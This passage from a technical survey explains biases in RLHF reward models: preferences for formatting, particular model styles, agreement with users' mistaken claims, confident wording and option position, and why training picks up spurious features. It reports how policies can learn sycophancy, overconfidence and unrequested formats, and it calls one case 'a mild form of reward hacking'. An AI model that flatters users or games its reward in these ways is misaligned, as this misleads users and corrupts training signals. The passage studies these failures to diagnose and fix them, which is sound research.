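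They then compared this with *online* training, in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score. For this comparison they chose a Llama 3 model that initially used less formatting. After one round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as a policy trained offline on 60,000. Formatting increased further in later rounds, and PPO also led to more formatting than offline DPO.

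Offline and online training used the same number of prompts, so the extra formatting must come from the repeated scoring. Offline training can only use the formatting differences in the original responses. In online training, each round starts from a policy that already uses more formatting, and the reward model scores text that the original policy rarely wrote. The experiment used deliberately biased reward models, so it shows how strongly online training can amplify a format preference, but not how much it does with ordinary reward models.

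### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people and reward models to judge the same pairs. They tested five features, which their example question about the benefits of exercise illustrates:

| Feature | Base answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Names three benefits in one sentence | Adds jogging, cycling, session length and cortisol |
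| Structure | Gives the benefits in prose | Gives them as a numbered list |
| Jargon | Mentions blood pressure and body weight | Mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" |
| Sycophancy | States the benefits | Praises the user's insightful question first |
| Vagueness | Explains how exercise lowers diabetes risk | Lists broad claims, such as that exercise supports health |

GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data as Wang and colleagues' Gemma model.

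On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this figure miscalibration, but it only measures how often their choices differed, not whether score gaps match preference rates.

The reward models disagreed with people on more than 50% of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than chance. They disagreed on only 12.6% of the pairs for structure, where they picked the response with a list 89.5% of the time and people picked it about as often.

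When two answers have the same content, it is reasonable to prefer the one with a list. But each Hard pair in *RM-Bench* contains a correct answer and a wrong one, so people's liking for lists doesn't justify the low accuracy on the benchmark.

The disagreement rate also depends on how much people agree with each other. If people and a reward model each independently picked the list 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on only 19% of the pairs. The measured 12.6% is therefore less impressive than it seems. On sycophancy, people were split roughly evenly, so independent choices would disagree about half the time. The measured rate was 40.6%, and part of it probably reflects noise in the votes of only three people. The results for jargon and vagueness are stronger evidence of a fault, because a rate above 50% requires the reward models to lean in a different direction from people.

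Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs to look for causes. When only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data, but their measurements also fit a simpler explanation. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly that gap would match the training labels, yet it would score the jargon version higher whenever the two answers were otherwise equal. A policy could exploit even this small bonus.

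This account doesn't explain why vague answers score well. Vagueness, length and sycophancy each had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the test pairs. A reward model that learned these correlations correctly would have agreed with people more often, so the cause must be something else in the data or the starting model.

### When an unrequested format scores highest

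Format can affect scores even if both responses in every training pair share it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a possible explanation in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starting with the prompt offset, which the loss does not determine.

In principle, the offset depends only on the prompt. But a reward model reads the prompt and response as one text, and the responses to a prompt often share a format. If someone asks for an academic paper, nearly all the responses in the data will be academic papers. The reward model can then attach the offset to the combination of the request and the format:

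$$r(x,y) = r'(x,y) + C(x,\bar{y})$$

Here $r'$ is the score without the bias, and $\bar{y}$ is the typical response, or template. The term $C(x,\bar{y})$ is the *prompt-template bias*. Both responses in every training pair follow the template, so this term cancels and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't limit its size.

The trouble starts when a response uses a template from another kind of prompt. Suppose prompt $x_a$ asks for an academic paper on one topic and prompt $x_b$ asks for a brief on another. During training, the policy answers $x_b$ with an academic paper, $y_{ab}$, instead of a brief, $y_b$. The paper gets the higher score if

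$$r'(x_b,y_{ab}) + C(x_b,\bar{y}_a) > r'(x_b,y_b) + C(x_b,\bar{y}_b)$$

For example, the paper's template might add 5 points to its score and the brief's template 2. If quality adds 1 point for the brief and none for the paper, the paper still scores higher, 5 to 3. PPO would then train the policy to write papers when users ask for briefs.

Wang and colleagues give an example from a real reward model, where the prompt asks for a distinctive, easily understood advertising phrase about healthy eating. A passage in the style of a technology article, about a plate that analyses its contents, scores −3.01, slightly higher than an actual advertisement at −3.15. A personal reflection scores −7.50 and a diary entry −7.88.

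The article scores only 0.14 higher than the advertisement, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%, although only one of them does what the user asked. But even a small difference can affect training if it recurs across many prompts.

The derivation shows that the loss permits this error, but not how often it occurs. It assumes that the unbiased score $r'$ barely penalises a response in the wrong format. That is plausible if the training data only contains responses in the requested format, since the reward model then has no examples of this mistake. Pairs in which a response loses because of its format would provide those examples.

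### The styles of particular language models

Language models also differ in phrasing and word choice, and a reward model may have learned to score some of these styles higher than others. Fein and colleagues tested this with the same five reward models that they used to study length. They began by measuring how typical a response $y$ is of a language model $m$:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

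Here $P_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives the response. Dividing by the number of bytes makes language models comparable even if they tokenize text differently. The result is the negative cross-entropy per byte.

Ordinary phrases are likely under every language model, so a high value doesn't reveal a particular style. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract the median for the other language models in a panel:

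$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. If one model's value is −0.5 and the median of the others is −0.6, the difference is +0.1, and the text is more typical of that model than of the rest. The researchers calculated this difference for 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user prompts, and correlated it with each reward model's scores.

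| Reward model | Average size, ten language models | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |

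The correlations are weak on average, at about 0.1, but each reward model has at least one between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation in score ranks that goes with style, which is about 1% for the average correlation and 14% for the largest. The pattern also held with other averages, other units of length and smaller panels.

Reward models don't simply favour text typical of the language model they were built on. All five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa. The reward model built on Qwen3 0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text typical of Qwen3 0.6B (−0.05).

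Some of these correlations may reflect quality rather than style. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, which is older and weaker than most of the panel, and people might also rate that text lower. The correlations also pool all the prompts, so differences between prompts can affect them, as they did for length. To isolate style, researchers would need to compare equally good responses to the same prompt.

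*CHARM* compares reward model scores with human votes on whole language models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues had five reward models score many language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each language model's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Overall, language models with higher ratings also got higher scores.

Some models scored far higher than expected from their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model further trained on preference pairs, which sometimes outscored models with much higher ratings. The other over-scored models had also gone through preference training. This training may have taught them to produce features that reward models score highly, which would make the over-scoring a mild form of reward hacking.

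To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues compare two win rates. The Elo ratings imply that people prefer model $O$ to a reference model $R$ at a rate of

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

The reward model implies another rate, $\hat{P}(O)$, which is the average of $\sigma(\text{gap})$ over all prompts. The *mismatch degree* is the difference between the two, relative to the larger of $P(O)$ and $1-P(O)$:

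$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P}(O) - P(O)|}{\max\big(P(O),\,1-P(O)\big)}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the reference for the over-scored Gemma model, four of the five reward models had a mismatch degree between 0.51 and 0.64. For example, if the Elo ratings implied a 40% win rate for the Gemma model, a mismatch degree of 0.64 would mean the reward model implied about 78%.

Part of this mismatch may come from the scale of the scores, because overconfidence can increase the mismatch even when the ranking is right. But scale can't explain why a lower-rated model scores above a higher-rated one. Elo ratings are also an imperfect standard, because Arena voters tend to choose formatted answers.

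Formatting probably explains some of the over-scoring. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight language models with a reward model trained to ignore bold text and lists, Llama 3 70B fell three places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two. But a general preference for elaborate answers can't be the only reason four of the five reward models over-scored the Gemma model. The fifth, BTRM, had the lowest accuracy on the Hard pairs of *RM-Bench*, at 37.1%, yet it had by far the smallest mismatch, at 0.16.

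## Does the score reward agreement, confidence and position, and does it use the prompt?

A response's length and formatting can be measured without the prompt, but agreement depends on it, because the same "Yes, that's right" can be a good answer to one claim and a bad answer to another. A reward model that favours agreement must be using the prompt, though not in the way its developers want.

### Agreement with the user

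Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways. The tests in the previous section covered flattery, such as calling a user's question insightful. Other tests measure whether a reward model favours responses that accept a user's mistaken claim.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each prompt they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that argues convincingly that the user is right. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

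The 95% figure partly reflects detail and polish. People wrote the bare corrections, which explain nothing, while each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a related reward model. The researchers wanted replies like those a capable but sycophantic policy might produce. The explained corrections are a fairer comparison, though they didn't go through the same selection.

Human judges made similar mistakes. Crowdworkers without internet access tended to prefer a correction with an explanation over a false reply, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore score some false replies above the corrections.

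Whether best-of-N selection increases sycophancy depends on the available responses. Sharma and colleagues instructed a language model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies per misconception and used the reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always prefers the truth. But the reward model didn't favour agreement everywhere. When it selected from 32 ordinary samples, the answers became less likely to follow a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's mistake.

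More recently, Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They had the user suggest an answer in a sentence added to each prompt, then checked which option scored highest. The main results include only questions where the reward model scored the right option highest without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Right unaided: follows a wrong suggestion | Right unaided: follows a right suggestion | Wrong unaided: follows a right suggestion |
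|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 44% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 39% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 47% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 44% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% | 82% |

The last column is a simple average over the four datasets. The reward models followed a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had all ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no opinion.

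The restriction to those questions matters because a user's suggestion is useful evidence when a reward model can't identify which of four answers is right. A test that included questions the model can't answer would count reasonable deference as sycophancy.

Some reasonable deference may still remain, because a reward model can rank the right answer first by a tiny margin. Suppose users who suggest one of two options are right 75% of the time. On a calibrated scale, the suggestion should raise that option's score relative to the other by log 3, or about 1.1. A reward model that favours the other option by only 0.5 should therefore side with the user, while one that favours it by 3 should not. The test counts a switch as a failure in both cases.

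The restriction also works poorly for DeBERTa. Its accuracy is close to chance on several tests, so it probably got many of the questions right by chance. It follows right and wrong suggestions about equally often, which is consistent with a model that has little ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The Allen Institute's model shows a strong pull towards agreement more clearly. It changes 58% of its right answers when the user suggests a wrong one, but almost none when the user suggests the same answer. The same pull corrects 82% of its mistakes when the user is right, about twice the rate of the other models. Removing the effect of agreement would therefore also remove some useful corrections.

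Human preference data shows a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, and used these to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

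A policy's sycophancy may not come from its reward model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in several open language models. It attributes most of the behaviour to pretraining and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and gives preference training a secondary role. But the preference stages it studied used DPO and a related method, so the result provides little evidence about how much sycophancy a scalar reward head adds under PPO.

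### Confident wording

A confident tone helps users when the answer is right and misleads them when it's wrong, so the score should reward confidence only in correct answers. This confidence is expressed in the response's text and is separate from the calibration of score gaps.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench. The prompt explained that the scale runs from 0 to 10. They chose low confidence scores at random from 0 to 3 and high ones from 7 to 10.

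The researchers first compared two versions of each response, one stating high confidence and the other low. The reward model ArmoRM consistently favoured the high-confidence version, for both chosen and rejected responses. The researchers then gave the chosen response a low confidence number and the rejected one a high number, and the rejected response outscored the chosen one far more often than it had without the numbers. A DPO-trained model also favoured high confidence, and an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B did so for rejected responses.

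This preference appears to affect policies. Leng and colleagues asked language models to state their confidence on common-sense questions. The stated values were spread across the scale before preference training and mostly high afterwards. To test the reward model's role, the researchers ran PPO on the same prompts with the original reward model and with one given extra training to favour high confidence only in chosen responses. The second policy's stated confidence matched its accuracy better. Since the prompts were the same, the reward model must have caused at least part of the overconfidence.

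Fein and colleagues tried the same idea with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", checking whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it ranked correctly. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.27 for the Allen Institute's model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen-based models, and zero for DeBERTa. Even in the best models, then, the score depends only weakly on whether confidence is warranted.

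In ordinary text, people express doubt in words. Fein and colleagues therefore compared "The answer is X" with a version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the expression of uncertainty, a reward model that can do the task should follow this order:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A direct correct answer is the most useful. A hedged correct answer comes next, because it still gives the right information. A hedged wrong answer should rank above a direct wrong one, because the reader can at least see that it may be wrong.

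| Reward model | Direct correct beats hedged correct | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 70% | 40% | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 98% | 46% | 5% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 99% | 28% | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 97% | 53% | 13% | 23.1 points |
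| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 95% | 52% | 26% | 22.6 points |

The percentages are simple averages over four datasets, and the first column covers only questions that the reward model ranked correctly. Its high values fit the ideal order, but direct wrong answers usually beat hedged wrong ones, which violates that order. The only exception is the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA, a dataset with believable wrong answers, where the hedged version won 63% of the time.

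The penalty for hedging is also large enough to outweigh correctness. Hedging the correct answer reduced average accuracy across the five models by 22.6 percentage points, from roughly 66% to 44%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

The three Skywork models usually penalise hedging even when they rank the correct answer below the wrong one. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of cases where it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and in 98.6% of cases where it had ranked it below. If this model's scores reflected doubt about the answer, hedging should have raised the score in many of the misranked cases. In the other two models, the penalty depends more on whether the model ranked the answers correctly. DeBERTa's figure was roughly 15 points lower on every dataset when it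 ranked them wrongly, and the Allen Institute's model fell from 84.6% to 23.5% on PlausibleQA, though only from 95.8% to 82.3% on MMLU.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for training. Suppose hedging lowers the score of a right answer by $h$ and raises the score of a wrong one by $k$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ gains from hedging, on average, when

$$(1-p)\,k > p\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{k}{h+k}$$

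With $h = 1$ and $k = 2$, the policy should hedge whenever its chance $p$ of being right is below 67%. But if hedging also lowers the score of wrong answers, it reduces the expected score at every value of $p$, so training favours a direct answer even when the policy is almost certainly wrong.

These tests use one hedging phrase and very short answers, so the size of the penalty may differ in longer text. A penalty for hedging is consistent with the first section's example about American elections, where a fluent but wrong answer scored higher than an admission of ignorance.

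### The order of the options

An answer's position in a list normally carries no information about whether it's correct. The exception is when the prompt gives the order a meaning, for example by asking for the first item. Otherwise, a preference for a position is always a fault, unlike a preference for agreement or confidence.

To measure this preference, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions between positions A, B, C and D. The questions stayed the same, so accuracy should have been equal at every position. They also wrote the options into a sentence of the form "The answer is either W, X, Y, or Z" and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last.

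| Reward model | Multiple choice: standard deviation across A–D | Free text: gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 15.0 to 27.7 points | 12.8 to 37.2 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.0 to 24.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.4 to 17.2 | 3.3 to 21.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 2.0 to 9.2 | 2.1 to 9.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.3 to 10.8 | 2.2 to 18.2 |

The ranges cover the four datasets. Fein and colleagues summarise the multiple-choice results as deviations of 2% to 28%, but the detailed results include a deviation of only 0.8 points. These are standard deviations, so the difference between the best and worst positions is larger. With four positions, a standard deviation of 27.7 points means a difference of at least 48 points.

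In the multiple-choice test, the response names a letter, so a reward model could just favour "The answer is A". The free-text test rules this out because the response contains only the answer, which is identical wherever the prompt lists it. The difference in score must therefore come from how the reward model combines the response with the order of the options in the prompt.

DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first. The size of the effect varied widely by task. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the free-text gap was 24.3 points on school mathematics, 1.8 on MMLU and zero on BigBench, a varied collection of tasks. A developer who tested only one subject could easily miss the problem. The practical risk is greatest where prompts offer choices, since reward models rarely score formal multiple-choice questions in training.

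### How much of the score depends on the prompt?

A reward model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss without using the prompt if tone or length is enough to tell the chosen response from the rejected one.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether reward scores depend on the prompt. They took response pairs from two of the datasets used to train the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B and replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the paired responses' scores stayed centred around their original values, so for these pairs the gap came mostly from the responses.

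To measure the two influences, the researchers split the score into a *prompt-related* part and a *prompt-free* part:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

The prompt-free part $r_2$ is the same whatever the user asked. The prompt-related part $r_1$ contains everything that changes with the prompt.

If we calculate $r_2$ by averaging a response's score over many prompts, a few extreme scores can distort the result. In an example from Mao and colleagues, response A scores a million and response B scores zero on 0.1% of prompts, while A scores zero and B scores 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B wins on 99.9% of prompts. Prompt offsets add to the problem because scores from different prompts have no common zero.

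The researchers therefore average preference probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta r(x)$ be the score gap between two responses under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting this number leaves a prompt-related gap that averages zero across prompts. For example, if the gap is 4, 2 and 0 under three equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt-related gaps are 2, 0 and −2. In the example with the extreme scores, the method correctly gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 in favour of B.

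The method is named after its derivation. Mao and colleagues require that preferences based on the prompt-related part share no information with the reward model's average preference between the two responses. Among the splits that meet this condition, they choose the one that leaves the most information in the prompt-related preferences, and they prove that the equation above gives this split. The equation's left-hand side always falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the solution without training another model.

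The split depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Ideally, a prompt's weight would be proportional to the probability that it produces both responses. Nobody can calculate that probability for most datasets, so the researchers give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other prompts. Suppose a pair has a gap of 4 under its original prompt and 0 under all others. The prompt-free gap is 0.2 when the original prompt's weight is 10%, 2 when it is 50% and 3.8 when it is 90%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so the split is better for comparing pairs than for stating what share of a score is independent of the prompt.

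Two experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model illustrate the split. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of the training pairs. The prompt-free gap grew quickly for those pairs and shrank for the rest, as a general preference for longer responses would produce.

In the second experiment, the researchers copied half of the pairs, added an instruction to each copied prompt to respond as briefly or as fully as possible, and reversed the label to fit, so that the correct choice depended on the prompt. The part of the score that did not depend on the prompt still came to account for most of the gap between responses. The resulting model averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone. Guessing gives 50%, so neither model was useful, and the result may not hold for stronger ones.

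Mao and colleagues also trained larger models, postponing pairs that already had a large prompt-free gap. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This suggests that prompt-free preferences were harming the model trained the ordinary way, although changing which pairs the model saw may have helped in other ways.

A reward model can be right to prefer some responses regardless of the prompt. Clear writing is better than confused writing in reply to almost any question, and a true statement is usually better than a false one. A reward model with no prompt-free part would have to ignore these general qualities.

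A reward model can use the prompt and still appear to ignore it in the wrong-prompt test. Suppose a reward model gives 5 points for staying on topic and up to 1 point for clarity. Two on-topic responses, one clear and one confused, score 6 and 5. Under a random prompt, both are off topic and score 1 and 0. The gap is 1 both times, even though changing the prompt lowers both scores by 5. This reward model would correctly score a confused answer on the right topic (5) above a clear one on the wrong topic (1).

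The Llama-based Skywork model may work somewhat like this, since it makes almost no mistakes on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests staying on topic. The tests of agreement and position are further evidence that current reward models use the prompt, because adding a user's suggestion or reordering the options often changes which answer scores highest.

A stricter test would keep both responses on topic and change the prompt so that the better one becomes the worse one. Mao and colleagues did this in their second experiment by asking for a brief answer instead of a full one. A reward model that used the request properly would reverse its ranking. Developers could run the same test on a strong reward model with requests about tone, audience or format, and compare its rankings with people's choices under each version of the prompt.

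## Why does training pick up these features?

A reward head could learn to score responses on length, formatting or agreement because of the preference labels, the way the Bradley–Terry loss turns labels into weight updates, the pretrained language model underneath, or the choice to output a single number. The labels are the easiest cause to check because their effect follows directly from the loss.

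### How a weak correlation enters the score

Suppose a dataset contains pairs in which length is the only difference the reward model can detect, and the longer response wins 60% of them. If the model ignores length, the score gap is zero and the average loss on these pairs is 0.693. Scoring the longer response higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, lowers the loss to 0.673. The reduction is only 3%, but no other part of the loss counteracts it, so the model learns to score longer responses higher.

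A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if raters don't care about length. The raters may have picked the correct answer every time, and the correct answer may have been longer in 60% of the pairs. If the model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, length is then the best available predictor of the raters' choices.

A more capable reward model keeps the same length bonus. Suppose it identifies the correct answer in 75% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. When correctness and length favour the same response, their odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply, and the reward gap is 1.10 + 0.41 ≈ 1.50. At 95% accuracy, correctness contributes 2.94 and length still contributes 0.41. The bonus matters less because the other evidence is stronger, but it disappears only if the model is certain which answer is correct.

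Length is useful evidence of correctness only while longer answers are more often correct. Once a policy pads every answer, length no longer predicts correctness, but the reward model still gives longer answers higher scores.

### When the feature merely accompanies quality

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for DPO rather than reward models. In its simplified setting, where training only changes the weights on a fixed set of features, the DPO loss amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses. Training a linear reward head on fixed hidden states is also logistic regression of this kind, so the same mathematics applies.

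They divide the features into causal ones, which determine true quality, and spurious ones, which don't. For small score gaps, they replace the sigmoid with a straight line, which makes the equations solvable. With one feature of each kind, scaled so that the squared difference within a pair averages 1, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences in the causal and spurious features between chosen and rejected responses, and $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences, which measures how closely they are related.

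Moya and colleagues identify two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight. One is *mean bias*, where chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The other is *correlation leakage*, where the feature varies together with a causal one. They prove that either makes the weight "generically" nonzero, meaning in all cases except those where the two terms cancel. The table shows the weights for quality and length when $\rho = 0.5$ and $\mu_c = 0.2$:

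| Average length advantage of chosen responses ($\mu_s$) | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The middle row is the exception. Its raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and judge by quality alone. Chosen responses are still longer on average because good responses tend to be longer, but length predicts nothing further once quality is known. With unlimited data and complete training, exact logistic regression therefore gives length a weight of zero. In the bottom row, raters favour length itself, so length gets a bonus. In the top row, chosen responses are no longer than rejected ones, even though better responses tend to be longer. This implies that raters dislike length, so length gets a penalty.

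Correlation with quality is therefore not enough to make training pick up these features. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* makes the stronger claim that training puts weight on how good a response looks even if the labels perfectly match how good it is. This can only happen if something else keeps training from reaching the exact solution.

Training likely picks up these features in part because the reward model measures quality imperfectly, as in the example of a reward model that identifies the correct answer 75% of the time. Unanimous labels are another likely reason, because the loss then has no minimum at finite weights, so the final weights depend on how training proceeds.

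Short training can also leave a spurious weight. If all weights start at zero, each one initially grows in proportion to its average difference, whatever the cause of that difference. In the middle row of the table, the weight on length therefore starts growing half as fast as the weight on quality. In the straight-line approximation, it peaks at 0.08, when the weight on quality is 0.25, and then falls back to zero. The more strongly length and quality are correlated, the longer the fall takes. Developers usually stop after one or two passes over the data, which may be too early for the weight to reach zero.

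### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Moya and colleagues split a model's error on new data into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from a change in how the spurious features relate to quality. More pairs from the same source don't reduce this second part, because they contain the same correlation.

One experiment tested this on a small neural network, using artificial causal and spurious features scrambled together so that the network couldn't read them separately. The test data reversed the correlation. The network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, well below chance, and accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

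In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to recommend one of two hotels. The better choice depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Other features, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect which hotel was better but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data.

| Training data | Test: correlation kept | Test: correlation removed | Test: correlation reversed |
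|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with little spurious contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with large spurious contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The researchers propose a fix called *tie training*, which adds the ties in the table. Each tie is a pair of equally good options that differ in spurious features. They pick the winner of each pair at random and leave the loss unchanged.

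Over many pairs of equally good options, random labels shrink the score gap towards zero, because the Bradley–Terry loss has a larger gradient when a label disagrees with the model than when it agrees. At a gap of 1, a label that agrees widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, and a label that disagrees narrows it with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. Since the options are equally good, the model can only shrink the gap by reducing the weight on the features that differ between them.

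In the earlier example, the longer response won 60% of the pairs. If the developer adds an equal number of ties with random labels, it wins 55% of the combined set, and the best gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20. For the simplified model, Moya and colleagues derive a general bound:

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_s^{\text{with ties}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_s\rVert} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

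Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ is the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the same average in ties. If $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, making ties 25% of the data cuts the spurious weight to at most 38% of its original size.

With the share of ties unchanged, the network's accuracy on the reversed test rose from 25% to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. In the hotel experiment, the tie-trained models also saw more data, but the high-contrast ties worked much better than the other set of ties, which was the same size. The share of ties in that experiment is unclear because the post gives it as 30%, while the paper reports $\alpha = 0.3$, which would mean 70% by the paper's own definition.

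*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) improves the choice of ties. If a model already gives two equally good responses very different scores, it must be relying on something irrelevant, so training on that tie is likely to help. Selecting ties by the size of this gap, or by a more direct estimate of their effect, reduced spurious reliance about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties did.

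All this evidence comes from DPO and artificial data, and a correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than the imbalances in real preference data. The method also needs someone to recognise when two responses are equally good. A rater who is easily swayed by a confident tone may judge a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one equally good, and training on that tie would reduce the weight on correctness. The researchers acknowledge in the discussion under their post that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available for finding ties.

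### Why subtle errors produce weak updates

The labels determine which features lower the loss, but not how quickly the model learns each one. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the speed depends on how far apart the two responses' hidden states are.

The derivation is short. The score gap is $d = w^{\top}(h_w - h_l)$, so its derivative with respect to the head's weights $w$ is $h_w - h_l$. Multiplying this by the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap gives the gradient at the head:

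$$\nabla_w \,\text{loss} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,(h_w - h_l)$$

and its size is

$$\lVert\nabla_w \,\text{loss}\rVert = \big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is the distance between the hidden states, which doesn't depend on whether the ranking is right.

Suppose one pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, and another contrasts working code with almost identical code that has a single bug:

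| Pair | Score gap | Prediction error | Distance | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and harmful answer, ranked correctly | 2 | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2 |
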